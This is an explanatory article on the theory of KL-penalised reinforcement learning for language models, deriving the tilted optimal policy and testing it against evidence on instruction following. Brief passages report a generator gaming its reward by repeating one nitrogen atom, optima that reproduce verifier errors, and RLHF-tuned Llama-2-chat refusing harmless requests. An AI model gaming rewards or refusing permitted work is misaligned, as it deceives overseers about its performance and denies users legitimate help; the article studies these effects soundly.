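# What the theory of KL-regularised reinforcement learning explains about instruction following, self-correction and reasoning in language models

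## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty?

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A program generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts the model after its main training. The model generates responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-reward responses more probable. The penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in statistics, keeps the model close to the version it started from.

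The best possible result of this training has an exact formula, which is unusual in deep learning. Several researchers have used the formula to explain why trained models follow instructions, correct their own answers and solve reasoning problems.

### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, but the continuation may not be useful. For example, it may follow a user's question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore collect examples of good responses and continue the next-token training on those, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

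In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model generates its own responses to prompts from a data set, rather than learning from supplied ones, and receives scores from an outside source. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses sampled from its current version. The "policy" is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers also keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for diverging from it. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

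The reward can come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a network to score each continuation, with a higher score meaning a higher predicted chance of being picked. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 across a broad range of written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

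For some tasks, a program called a verifier can score the response. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs generated code against tests, and returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the response contains a chain of reasoning and a final answer, but the reward typically depends only on the answer. A response that reaches the right answer by a bad argument then scores as well as one that reaches it by a good argument.

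### The KL divergence

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over outcomes $x$ drawn from $P$. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

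Take a question with two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence from policy to reference is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37\ \text{nats}.$$

With the two distributions swapped, the result is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51\ \text{nats}.$$

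The KL divergence therefore depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not strictly a distance. The two orders can give values that differ by much more than this. If the policy gives "no" zero probability, the divergence from policy to reference rises only to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, while the divergence from reference to policy becomes infinite.

The penalty in language model training uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the policy as the first argument. Abandoning a response that the reference model often gives therefore incurs a fairly small penalty. Adopting a response that the reference model almost never gives incurs a large one, though perhaps smaller than one would guess. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half takes about 6.2 nats of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policies 6 nats on one task and 10 on another,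 for continuations of about two dozen tokens. If the reference probability of a response is exactly zero, any policy that gives the response has infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. They draw a response from the policy, compute its log-probability under both models, and take the difference. This difference can be negative for a single response, even though the divergence, which is its expected value, is never negative.

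### The objective

The training objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, averaged over prompts from the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[R_x(\pi)-\beta\,K_x(\pi)\big],$$

where $R_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $K_x(\pi)$ is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model on that prompt.

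The number $\beta$ sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose that "yes" is the correct response in the example above and earns a reward of 1. Increasing its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of $0.37\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is under 0.04, so the move improves the overall score. At $\beta=2$ the penalty is 0.74, and the policy would score better by staying at 0.5, though a smaller move would still improve the score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy moves in pursuit of reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that with no penalty, the objective favours putting all probability on the highest-reward response.

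The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model, and used $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.03$ for two summarisation tasks.

They gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping some variety. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores can be trusted, since the reward model was trained only on text resembling the reference model's output. For their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, since labelers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. The second reason is weaker when a verifier supplies the reward, because a check against a known answer stays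 reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Practice seems to reflect this. *DéjàQ* (2026) includes the KL term in the RLVR objective, *Hybrid-LoRA* omits it, and according to Lambert many recipes for reasoning models switch it off.

### PPO and GRPO

The two best-known algorithms for optimising the objective are both policy-gradient methods. They sample responses, calculate an "advantage" for each token (how much better the outcome was than expected), and adjust the network's parameters to make tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable.

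*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Because this ratio can cause destructively large updates, PPO clips it to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped products. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. PPO measures the advantage against the prediction of another large network, the value function, which estimates at each token the reward still to come. The KL penalty is part of the reward, so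 the algorithm maximises $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Unlike this penalty, clipping limits movement away from the policy of a few steps ago, so a long series of small clipped steps can still end far from the reference model.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but removes the value function. It samples a group of responses for each prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. In the usual form, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives the same advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides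 no training signal from the reward. The standard version also puts the KL term directly in the loss, whereas PPO includes it in the reward.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates large language models and comes from control theory, the study of how best to steer a system. In the mid-2000s, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considered systems that move at random between states unless a controller changes the transition probabilities. Todorov penalised these changes by the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. This penalty gives a closed-form solution to a problem that normally requires a laborious search over actions. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) wrote the entire control objective as a single KL divergence over trajectories. Finding the best control then becomes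 a probabilistic inference problem, so standard approximate inference methods apply. They also showed that path integral control, an earlier method of Kappen's, is a special case.

In this work the uncontrolled dynamics encoded what was physically possible, such as which blocks a robot could move. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, replaced these dynamics with a trained sequence model. They trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory while penalising divergence from the original network. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. Tuning reduced this to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned versions' melodies. For comparison, the team also trained a network on the music rules alone. Its notes were about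 as probable under the original network as random picks from the 38 available, so it had lost nearly everything it had learned from the songs.

The same team's second experiment, which tuned a generator of molecules for chemical validity and drug-like properties, had more mixed results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the model drifted towards simple carbon-heavy strings, and one measure of drug-likeness fell. The researchers had to add special penalties after seeing that the model could collect reward by emitting a single nitrogen atom over and over. Keeping the model close to the data apparently did not make up for a poor reward function.

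Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using rewards based on human choices. When the model was tuned using 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments the team set a target divergence and used a feedback rule to adjust $\beta$ during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, later practice returned to a small constant $\beta$ or used no penalty.

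### Measuring the three abilities

"Instruction following", "self-correction" and "reasoning" are loose words, and a theory can only be compared with experiments if each stands for a number.

Instruction following is usually measured by win rate, which is how often judges prefer the trained model's response to another response to the same prompt. The judges may be people or another language model. Win rates are noisy because judges often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25% agreement. Judges can also reward the wrong thing. On one summarisation task, labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was a quick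 way to test accuracy. For a few instructions, such as a length limit, a program can check compliance, so the measure is the share of responses that comply.

Self-correction is the change in accuracy between a model's first and second attempts, when the model sees its first answer but gets no hint about whether it was right. The change depends on how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right answers it spoils. If a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, then corrects 10 wrong answers and spoils 6 right ones, its accuracy rises by 4 points. A model that corrects 4 and spoils none gains the same 4 points, so it is worth reporting both counts where possible.

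Reasoning is accuracy on problems whose answers a verifier can check, together with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem one time in ten. On a single try the first wins by 50% to 10%. With fifty tries it stays at 50%, and the second reaches 99.5%. With a 0/1 verifier the expected reward is the single-try accuracy, pass@1, so training pushes on that number directly. It affects pass@k for larger $k$ only as a side effect, and the effect can go either way.

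The formula for the optimum depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. It describes where training would end if the optimisation were perfect, but real training can stop short. Ziegler and colleagues tested this setup with a known reward, which let them estimate the optimum by sampling. Their policies were still well below it after two million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. A measured gain in win rate, second-attempt accuracy or pass@k may therefore come from those three inputs, or from the optimiser, on-policy sampling or the limits of the network. Which part of each ability can the formula explain?

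## What would a model look like if this training worked perfectly?

The objective has exactly one best policy, and finding it takes only a few lines of algebra. The algebra treats the policy as a table with one probability for each possible response, where the probabilities can take any values that sum to one. A real network can't set its probabilities this freely, but the best policy is a fixed target to compare it with.

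### Deriving the tilted distribution

The objective is an average over prompts. If changing the probabilities for one prompt leaves all the others alone, the best policy overall is simply the best policy for each prompt. So fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The score of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one. Taking $-\beta$ outside and writing $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

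$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its entries need not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The distribution $\pi^*$ is the tilted distribution. Replacing the denominator with $Z\pi^*(y)$ leaves

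$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum, with a score of $\beta\log Z$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out this proof, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it follows from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, without calculus. The proof requires $Z$ to be finite, which is guaranteed when the reward has an upper limit.

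The best probability for each response is its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each, and "yes" earns a reward of 1 while "no" earns 0. At $\beta=2$ the factor for "yes" is $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ and the factor for "no" is 1, so the best probability for "yes" is $1.65/2.65\approx0.62$. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor for "yes" is about 22,000, and its best probability is above 0.9999.

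### The shortfall of any other policy

Subtracting a policy's score from the optimum's gives an identity that holds for every policy, good or bad:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

In the yes/no example at $\beta=2$, the optimum scores 0.562 and a policy that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.164. The gap is 0.398, which is twice that policy's divergence of 0.199 nats from the tilted distribution. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) shows that the gap over a whole set of prompts is $\beta$ times the average divergence.

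The identity turns reward maximisation into distribution matching, even when the trainable network cannot represent $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, within any restricted set of policies, the policy with the highest score has the smallest divergence to the tilted distribution.

A policy with a small shortfall can still be very different from the target. At $\beta=0.01$, a policy one nat away scores only 0.01 lower. Because the policy is the first argument of the divergence, it can drop responses that hold half of the target's probability and be as little as 0.69 nats away, as it was with the yes/no question.

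### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of new evidence and renormalises. The tilted distribution has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood, which makes the optimal policy the posterior.

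For $e^{r/\beta}$ to be a probability, no reward can be above zero, and their derivation assumes this. The assumption loses no generality when the reward is bounded, because subtracting a constant from every reward multiplies every factor by the same amount, which $Z$ cancels. If a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, subtracting 1 makes these rewards 0 and −1. The evidence then behaves like a test that a correct answer always passes and an incorrect answer passes with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 1.8% at $\beta=0.25$.

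One can therefore sample from the optimum without any training. The procedure is to draw a response from the reference model, keep it if it is correct, keep it with probability 1.8% if it is not, and otherwise draw again. If the reference model is right one time in ten, this takes 8.6 draws on average. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering and reinforcement learning as two ways to reach the same posterior. Reinforcement learning corresponds to variational inference, which looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of distributions that is easy to work with. It does the extra computation during training and produces a model that can answer without a verifier.

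Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward with no penalty makes a model degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results to the penalised version. They therefore credit the success of both methods to minimising a divergence. This is a fair argument for choosing a target distribution explicitly, but it does not show that this particular posterior is a good target. Bayes' theorem does not fix $\beta$, which decides how strongly the evidence counts, and they concede that their view offers little help in choosing it.

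In RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted distribution gives the same curve for small movements. If the reward has variance $\sigma^2$ under the starting model, a weak tilt raises expected reward by about $\sigma^2/\beta$ and gives a KL divergence of about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This curve describes the optima at different values of $\beta$. It describes a single training run only if the run passes through those optima, which is a separate claim.

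### The optimum as an energy-based model

The perfectly trained model can also be described as an energy-based model, a idea from statistical physics in which each outcome has an energy and a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$, so low-energy outcomes are common. Tan and Hong treat the reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure, which is the weight each response has before energy is taken into account. The coefficient $\beta$ acts as the temperature, although physicists often use $\beta$ for inverse temperature. A large $\beta$ keeps the distribution close to the base measure, while a small $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward responses.

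The energy view draws attention to ratios. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

It does not cancel for responses to different prompts, since each prompt has its own $Z$.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that training is needed even when the optimum is known, because sampling from an energy-based model over text usually takes too much computation. Computing $Z$ exactly means summing over every possible response, and the number of responses grows exponentially with length. They describe reinforcement learning as distilling the energy-based model into one that writes a token at a time.

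In the tilted distribution, the probability of a next token is its reference probability times a factor that depends on everything that could follow it. Suppose the reference model begins 20% of its solutions with algebra, and 30% of those succeed. It begins the other 80% with a diagram, and 5% of those succeed, so its overall success rate is 10%. At $\beta=0.25$, the factor is proportional to $0.7+0.3e^{4}\approx17.1$ for algebra and $0.95+0.05e^{4}\approx3.7$ for a diagram. The optimal policy therefore begins with algebra 54% of the time, even though the verifier never scores the opening itself.

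### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a verifier, the formulas become simple enough for hand calculation. Let $p$ be the reference success rate on a prompt. Every correct answer gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every incorrect one gets 1, so the accuracy of the optimal policy is

$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by $e^4\approx54.6$ gives odds of about 6 to 1, or an accuracy of about 0.86.

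The same $\beta$ has very different effects on different prompts. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 when the reference success rate $p$ is 0.1, and 0.45 when it is 0.5. When $p$ is already 0.9, the required $\beta$ is infinite, since the policy should not move. He suggests choosing a target accuracy and working out $\beta$ from it, rather than fixing $\beta$ directly. Running the verifier on a batch of reference samples gives the estimate of $p$ this requires.

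The KL cost also depends only on the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mu\log\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

This is the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability $\mu$ and the other with probability $p$. It depends only on $\mu$ and $p$ because tilting changes the split between correct and incorrect responses but leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. No policy with accuracy $\mu$ can have a smaller divergence, because any change to the relative probabilities within a group would increase it.

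In the example, the KL divergence is about 1.58 nats. As $\mu$ approaches 1, it rises towards $-\log p$, which is 2.30 nats for $p=0.1$. Perfect accuracy therefore requires a finite KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty. For an initial success rate of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 nats.

The table follows two correct answers, A and B, as the penalty weakens. Their reference probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02.

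| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 0.080 | 0.186 | 0.687 | 0.7997 | 0.8 |
| Correct answer B | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.172 | 0.1999 | 0.2 |
| All incorrect answers | 0.900 | 0.768 | 0.142 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| KL cost (nats) | 0 | 0.07 | 1.58 | 2.298 | 2.303 |

A is four times as probable as B in every column.

The coin formula also gives the shortfall of any policy that is itself a tilt of the reference model, provided the current accuracy comes first and the target accuracy second. Tan and Hong prove a version with the opposite order. For the untrained reference model in this example, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.363 with the current accuracy first, and swapping the order would give 0.396.

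### The filtered model

The last column of the table shows the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct. It gives each incorrect answer zero probability and divides the probability of each correct one by $p$. Sampling from the reference model until the verifier accepts an answer produces exactly this distribution.

Without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective singles out the filtered model. Any policy that is always correct earns the maximum expected reward of 1, whether it spreads its answers widely or repeats one of them for ever. With the penalty, the best policy approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks. The reason is that, for any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

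$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{filtered}})+\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered model is the always-correct policy closest to the reference model.

The filtered model, which varies its answers, scores only slightly higher than a policy that always gives answer A. Its divergence from the reference model is 2.30 nats, against 2.53 for the other policy. The filtered model's lead is 0.056 at $\beta=0.25$ and 0.002 at $\beta=0.01$, and the two policies tie at $\beta=0$. It is the theoretical optimum at every positive $\beta$, but its lead shrinks as the penalty weakens.

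For every positive $\beta$, the tilted distribution gives incorrect answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none, so the divergence from the tilted distribution to the filtered model is infinite. Dymetman points out that the divergence to the filtered model is also infinite from any ordinary language model, because such a model never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero. The filtered model therefore cannot replace the tilted distribution in the shortfall identity. The divergence from the filtered model to the tilted distribution is finite and shrinks to zero as $\beta$ does. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the filtered model as an explicit training target by switching to a family of divergences that avoids the problem.

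### What the formula guarantees

The objective has a single optimal policy. This policy exactly preserves the reference model's probability ratios among responses with equal reward, and it gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model.

The preserved ratios depend on the reward as well as the penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the optimum for self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has been shown a correct answer acts as the teacher. Even with a KL penalty to the base model, that optimum can widen the gap between the probabilities of two correct answers, because the teacher's signal is stronger for answers that resemble the one it was shown. In their toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered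 both regions at every positive $\beta$ they tried, while self-distillation settled on one.

A model can preserve the ratios between correct answers and still have little variety. If the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.0999 and the only other correct answer with probability 0.0001, the filtered model gives the first 99.9% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. Small differences in reward have a stronger effect. At $\beta=0.01$, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by $e^5\approx148$.

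The guarantee about new responses is weaker than it seems, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. In practice, the size of the multiplier matters more. Training can multiply the probability of a correct answer by at most $1/p$, and at a given $\beta$ by no more than $e^{1/\beta}$. With a reference success rate $p$ of one in a million and $\beta=0.25$, the optimal accuracy is only about 0.00005. Reaching 50% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.07.

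### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the network can represent any distribution. Blondel and colleagues note that the chain rule of probability can break any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities, so the required probabilities always exist. But a network of fixed size may be unable to compute them. Dymetman cites work showing that for some quite simple verifiers, no standard autoregressive model matches the filtered model exactly.

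The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues' runs did not do.

Treating each prompt separately is a third idealisation. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves its answer to one can change its answers to others. Even if prompts did not interact, the formulas would apply to each prompt and not to a benchmark average. For example, if the reference model's success rates on two problems are 0.19 and 0.01, the average is 0.10. At $\beta=0.25$ the optimal accuracies are 0.93 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.64, well below the 0.86 that the formula gives for a single problem at 0.10. Predicting a benchmark score therefore requires the full distribution of success rates.

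Finally, the derivation takes the reward as given, so the optimal policy reproduces any errors in it. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, applies the ratio formula to a proxy reward that ranks a worse output above a better one. If the two are equally probable under the reference model, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. Verifiers can be wrong too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trains a language model to replace every digit in a string according to a rule, with a verifier that checks only the last replacement in the final answer. This verifier passes every correct answer and some incorrect ones. Suppose the reference model passes 30% of the time but is correct only 10% of the time. Correct and wrongly passed answers earn the same reward, so they keep their ratio of 1 to 2. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy's measured reward approaches 1, but its accuracy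 never exceeds one third.

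## Does the theory explain why trained models follow instructions?

When asked "How do I get coffee out of a carpet?", a pretrained model will sometimes give a usable answer. In the theory's account of instruction following, this pretrained model is the reference model, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that people approve of more common, which doesn't require the model to learn anything new about cleaning carpets.

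### Conditioning on approval

Developers usually train a reward model on the assumption that a judge's choice between two responses depends only on the difference in their rewards. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

This makes $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ equal to the odds that the judge prefers $y_1$. Putting those odds into the ratio formula for the tilted distribution gives

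$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy at $\beta=1$ is the reference model updated on one judge's approval, and at $\beta=0.25$ it is updated as if four independent judges had all approved.

InstructGPT gives a sense of the sizes involved. Korbak and colleagues report that its annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally clear-cut, each annotator would be picking the better-liked response 83% of the time, which is odds of about 5 to 1. Suppose the reference model gives an evasive answer 20 times as often as a direct one, and annotators prefer the direct one at those odds. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy still gives the evasive answer 4 times as often. At $\beta=0.25$ the factor is about 600, and the direct answer becomes 30 times as common as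 the evasive one. (This takes the reward on its original scale.)

If the account is right, the reference model should be able to produce helpful answers before any reinforcement learning, and models trained with different penalties should be related in the way the formula predicts. The account doesn't cover whether people approve of the right things.

### How much was there before reinforcement learning?

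To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written, and only then applied reinforcement learning. The reference model in the reinforcement learning stage therefore already followed instructions to some extent. The tilted distribution is defined in terms of that reference model, so it doesn't explain how the model came to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. As Korbak and colleagues point out, it minimises the divergence from the distribution of the training examples to the model. The optimum is therefore the distribution of the examples, which does not depend on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning can make a response common even if the pretrained model almost never gave it, because there is no $\beta$ to limit the change.

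This earlier stage strongly affects how effective reinforcement learning looks. Suppose a pretrained model gives a useful answer 1% of the time and its fine-tuned version does so 50% of the time. With a reward of 1 for useful answers, 0 for others, and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a useful answer by $e^2\approx7.4$. This raises the pretrained model's rate to 7% and the fine-tuned model's to 88%.

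Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how both stages affect individual tokens. A tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answered 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7b the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's choice. The untuned model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Many of the exceptions were words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of a response. The untuned model mostly ranked the words that stated facts first.

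These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The untuned model was given the tuned model's text at every step, so it never had to start an answer on its own. A few unlikely tokens can also make a whole response very improbable. In a 200-token response, about 16 tokens would fall outside the untuned model's top three. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most one quarter, so the probability of the untuned model choosing all 16 is at most $4^{-16}$, or about one in four billion. That limit applies to one exact wording. The theory's account depends on the probability of giving any helpful answer, which is much higher and which token ranks do not measure.

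A prompting experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring it. Lin and colleagues prefixed each instruction with a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of harmful requests. The GPT-based judgements agreed with human judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons.

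| Version of Llama-2-7b | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, plain prompt | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Untuned, three examples in the prompt | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Vicuna) | 4.43 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF (Llama-2-chat) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Prompting the untuned model with three examples closes most of the gap between it and the tuned models. With a stronger base model, Mistral-7B, the prompted version averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. An untuned model clearly has the abilities a competent assistant needs, at least for chat. Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

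The table gives less support to the idea that reinforcement learning is what makes models follow instructions. Vicuna was tuned without it, and its average is within 0.01 of Llama-2-chat's. The two models learned from different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that reinforcement learning added little beyond a gain in safety. That gain seems to have come with refusals of harmless requests, as when the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The token rankings also suggest a small role for reinforcement learning, since Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, both tuned without it, departed from their base models about as rarely as Llama-2-chat did and on similar words.

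### Mixing the tuned and reference models

The formula itself allows a sharper test. Suppose a developer has trained a model with penalty $\beta$ and wants to know what a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced. The new optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the old multiplier raised to the power $\lambda$. Apart from a constant, the old multiplier is just the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's. So

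$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y)^{\,\lambda},$$

and the reward has dropped out. In the yes/no example from the previous section, the odds of "yes" at $\beta=2$ were 1.65 to 1. Taking $\lambda=4$ gives $1.65^4\approx7.4$, or a probability of 0.88, which matches what the formula gives directly for $\beta=0.5$.

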